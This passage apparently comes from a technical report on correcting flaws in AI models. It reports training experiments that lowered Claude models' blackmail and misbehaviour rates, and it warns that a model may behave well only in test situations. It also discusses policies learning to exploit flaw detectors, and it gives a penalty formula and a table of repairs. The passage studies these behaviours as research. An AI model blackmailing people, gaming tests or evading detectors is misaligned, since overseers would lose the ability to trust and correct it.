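Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting temptation in similar scenarios reduced the average rate of misbehavior on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

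A very different dataset, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did as well with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about those principles, together with stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

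Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer should exclude some of the situations used to measure a flaw from the training meant to correct it. Otherwise, a lower rate may show only that the model has learned to behave well in the test situations.

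### Choosing a repair

Changing β is the cheapest repair to try, but it does nothing for an inherited flaw that the reward ignores. The developer then has to change the prior or make the reward penalize the flaw. If flawed and sound responses otherwise earn the same reward, the penalty needed to reach a target rate is:

λ = β · log(odds of the flaw in the prior / target odds)

Reducing a flaw from 30% to 5% of responses takes a penalty of 0.21 points at β = 0.1 and 2.1 points at β = 1. These figures assume that the detector catches every flawed response. If it misses a tenth of them, the 0.21-point penalty leaves the flaw at 8%, and even an unlimited penalty leaves it at 4%. The remaining flaw rate could grow if the policy learns to produce flaws the detector misses.

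A developer who changes the prior doesn't need a detector during reward training, and the correction carries over to every agent later built on that prior. But changing the prior is slow and expensive when it requires new pretraining. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. Extra training on documents, or refitting a robot's skill prior, takes far less computing.

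| Flaw | Change | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-represented and inherited | Data | Remove the behavior, give it less weight (as with preference-weighted skills) or add better examples | Labels and retraining, with some risk to useful abilities |
| Over-represented and amplified | Reward | Correct the labels or subtract a penalty, such as the agreement penalty | A reliable detector, which the policy may learn to exploit |
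| Made by the reward | Reward, with a larger β in the meantime | Have people judge the agent's new behavior and retrain the reward model | New judgments in each round, and slower improvement |
| Missing behavior | Data, then exploration | Add a few demonstrations, as in curriculum training, then sample more attempts | Expert time, plus computing or robot time |
| False certainty | Penalty | Weaken the pull in unfamiliar situations by using a prior that is less certain there | More computing, and more room for rare bad actions |
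| Misplaced probability | Penalty | Rule out very unlikely actions with a support constraint, or have the agent ask for help | Lost rare good actions, or people on call |
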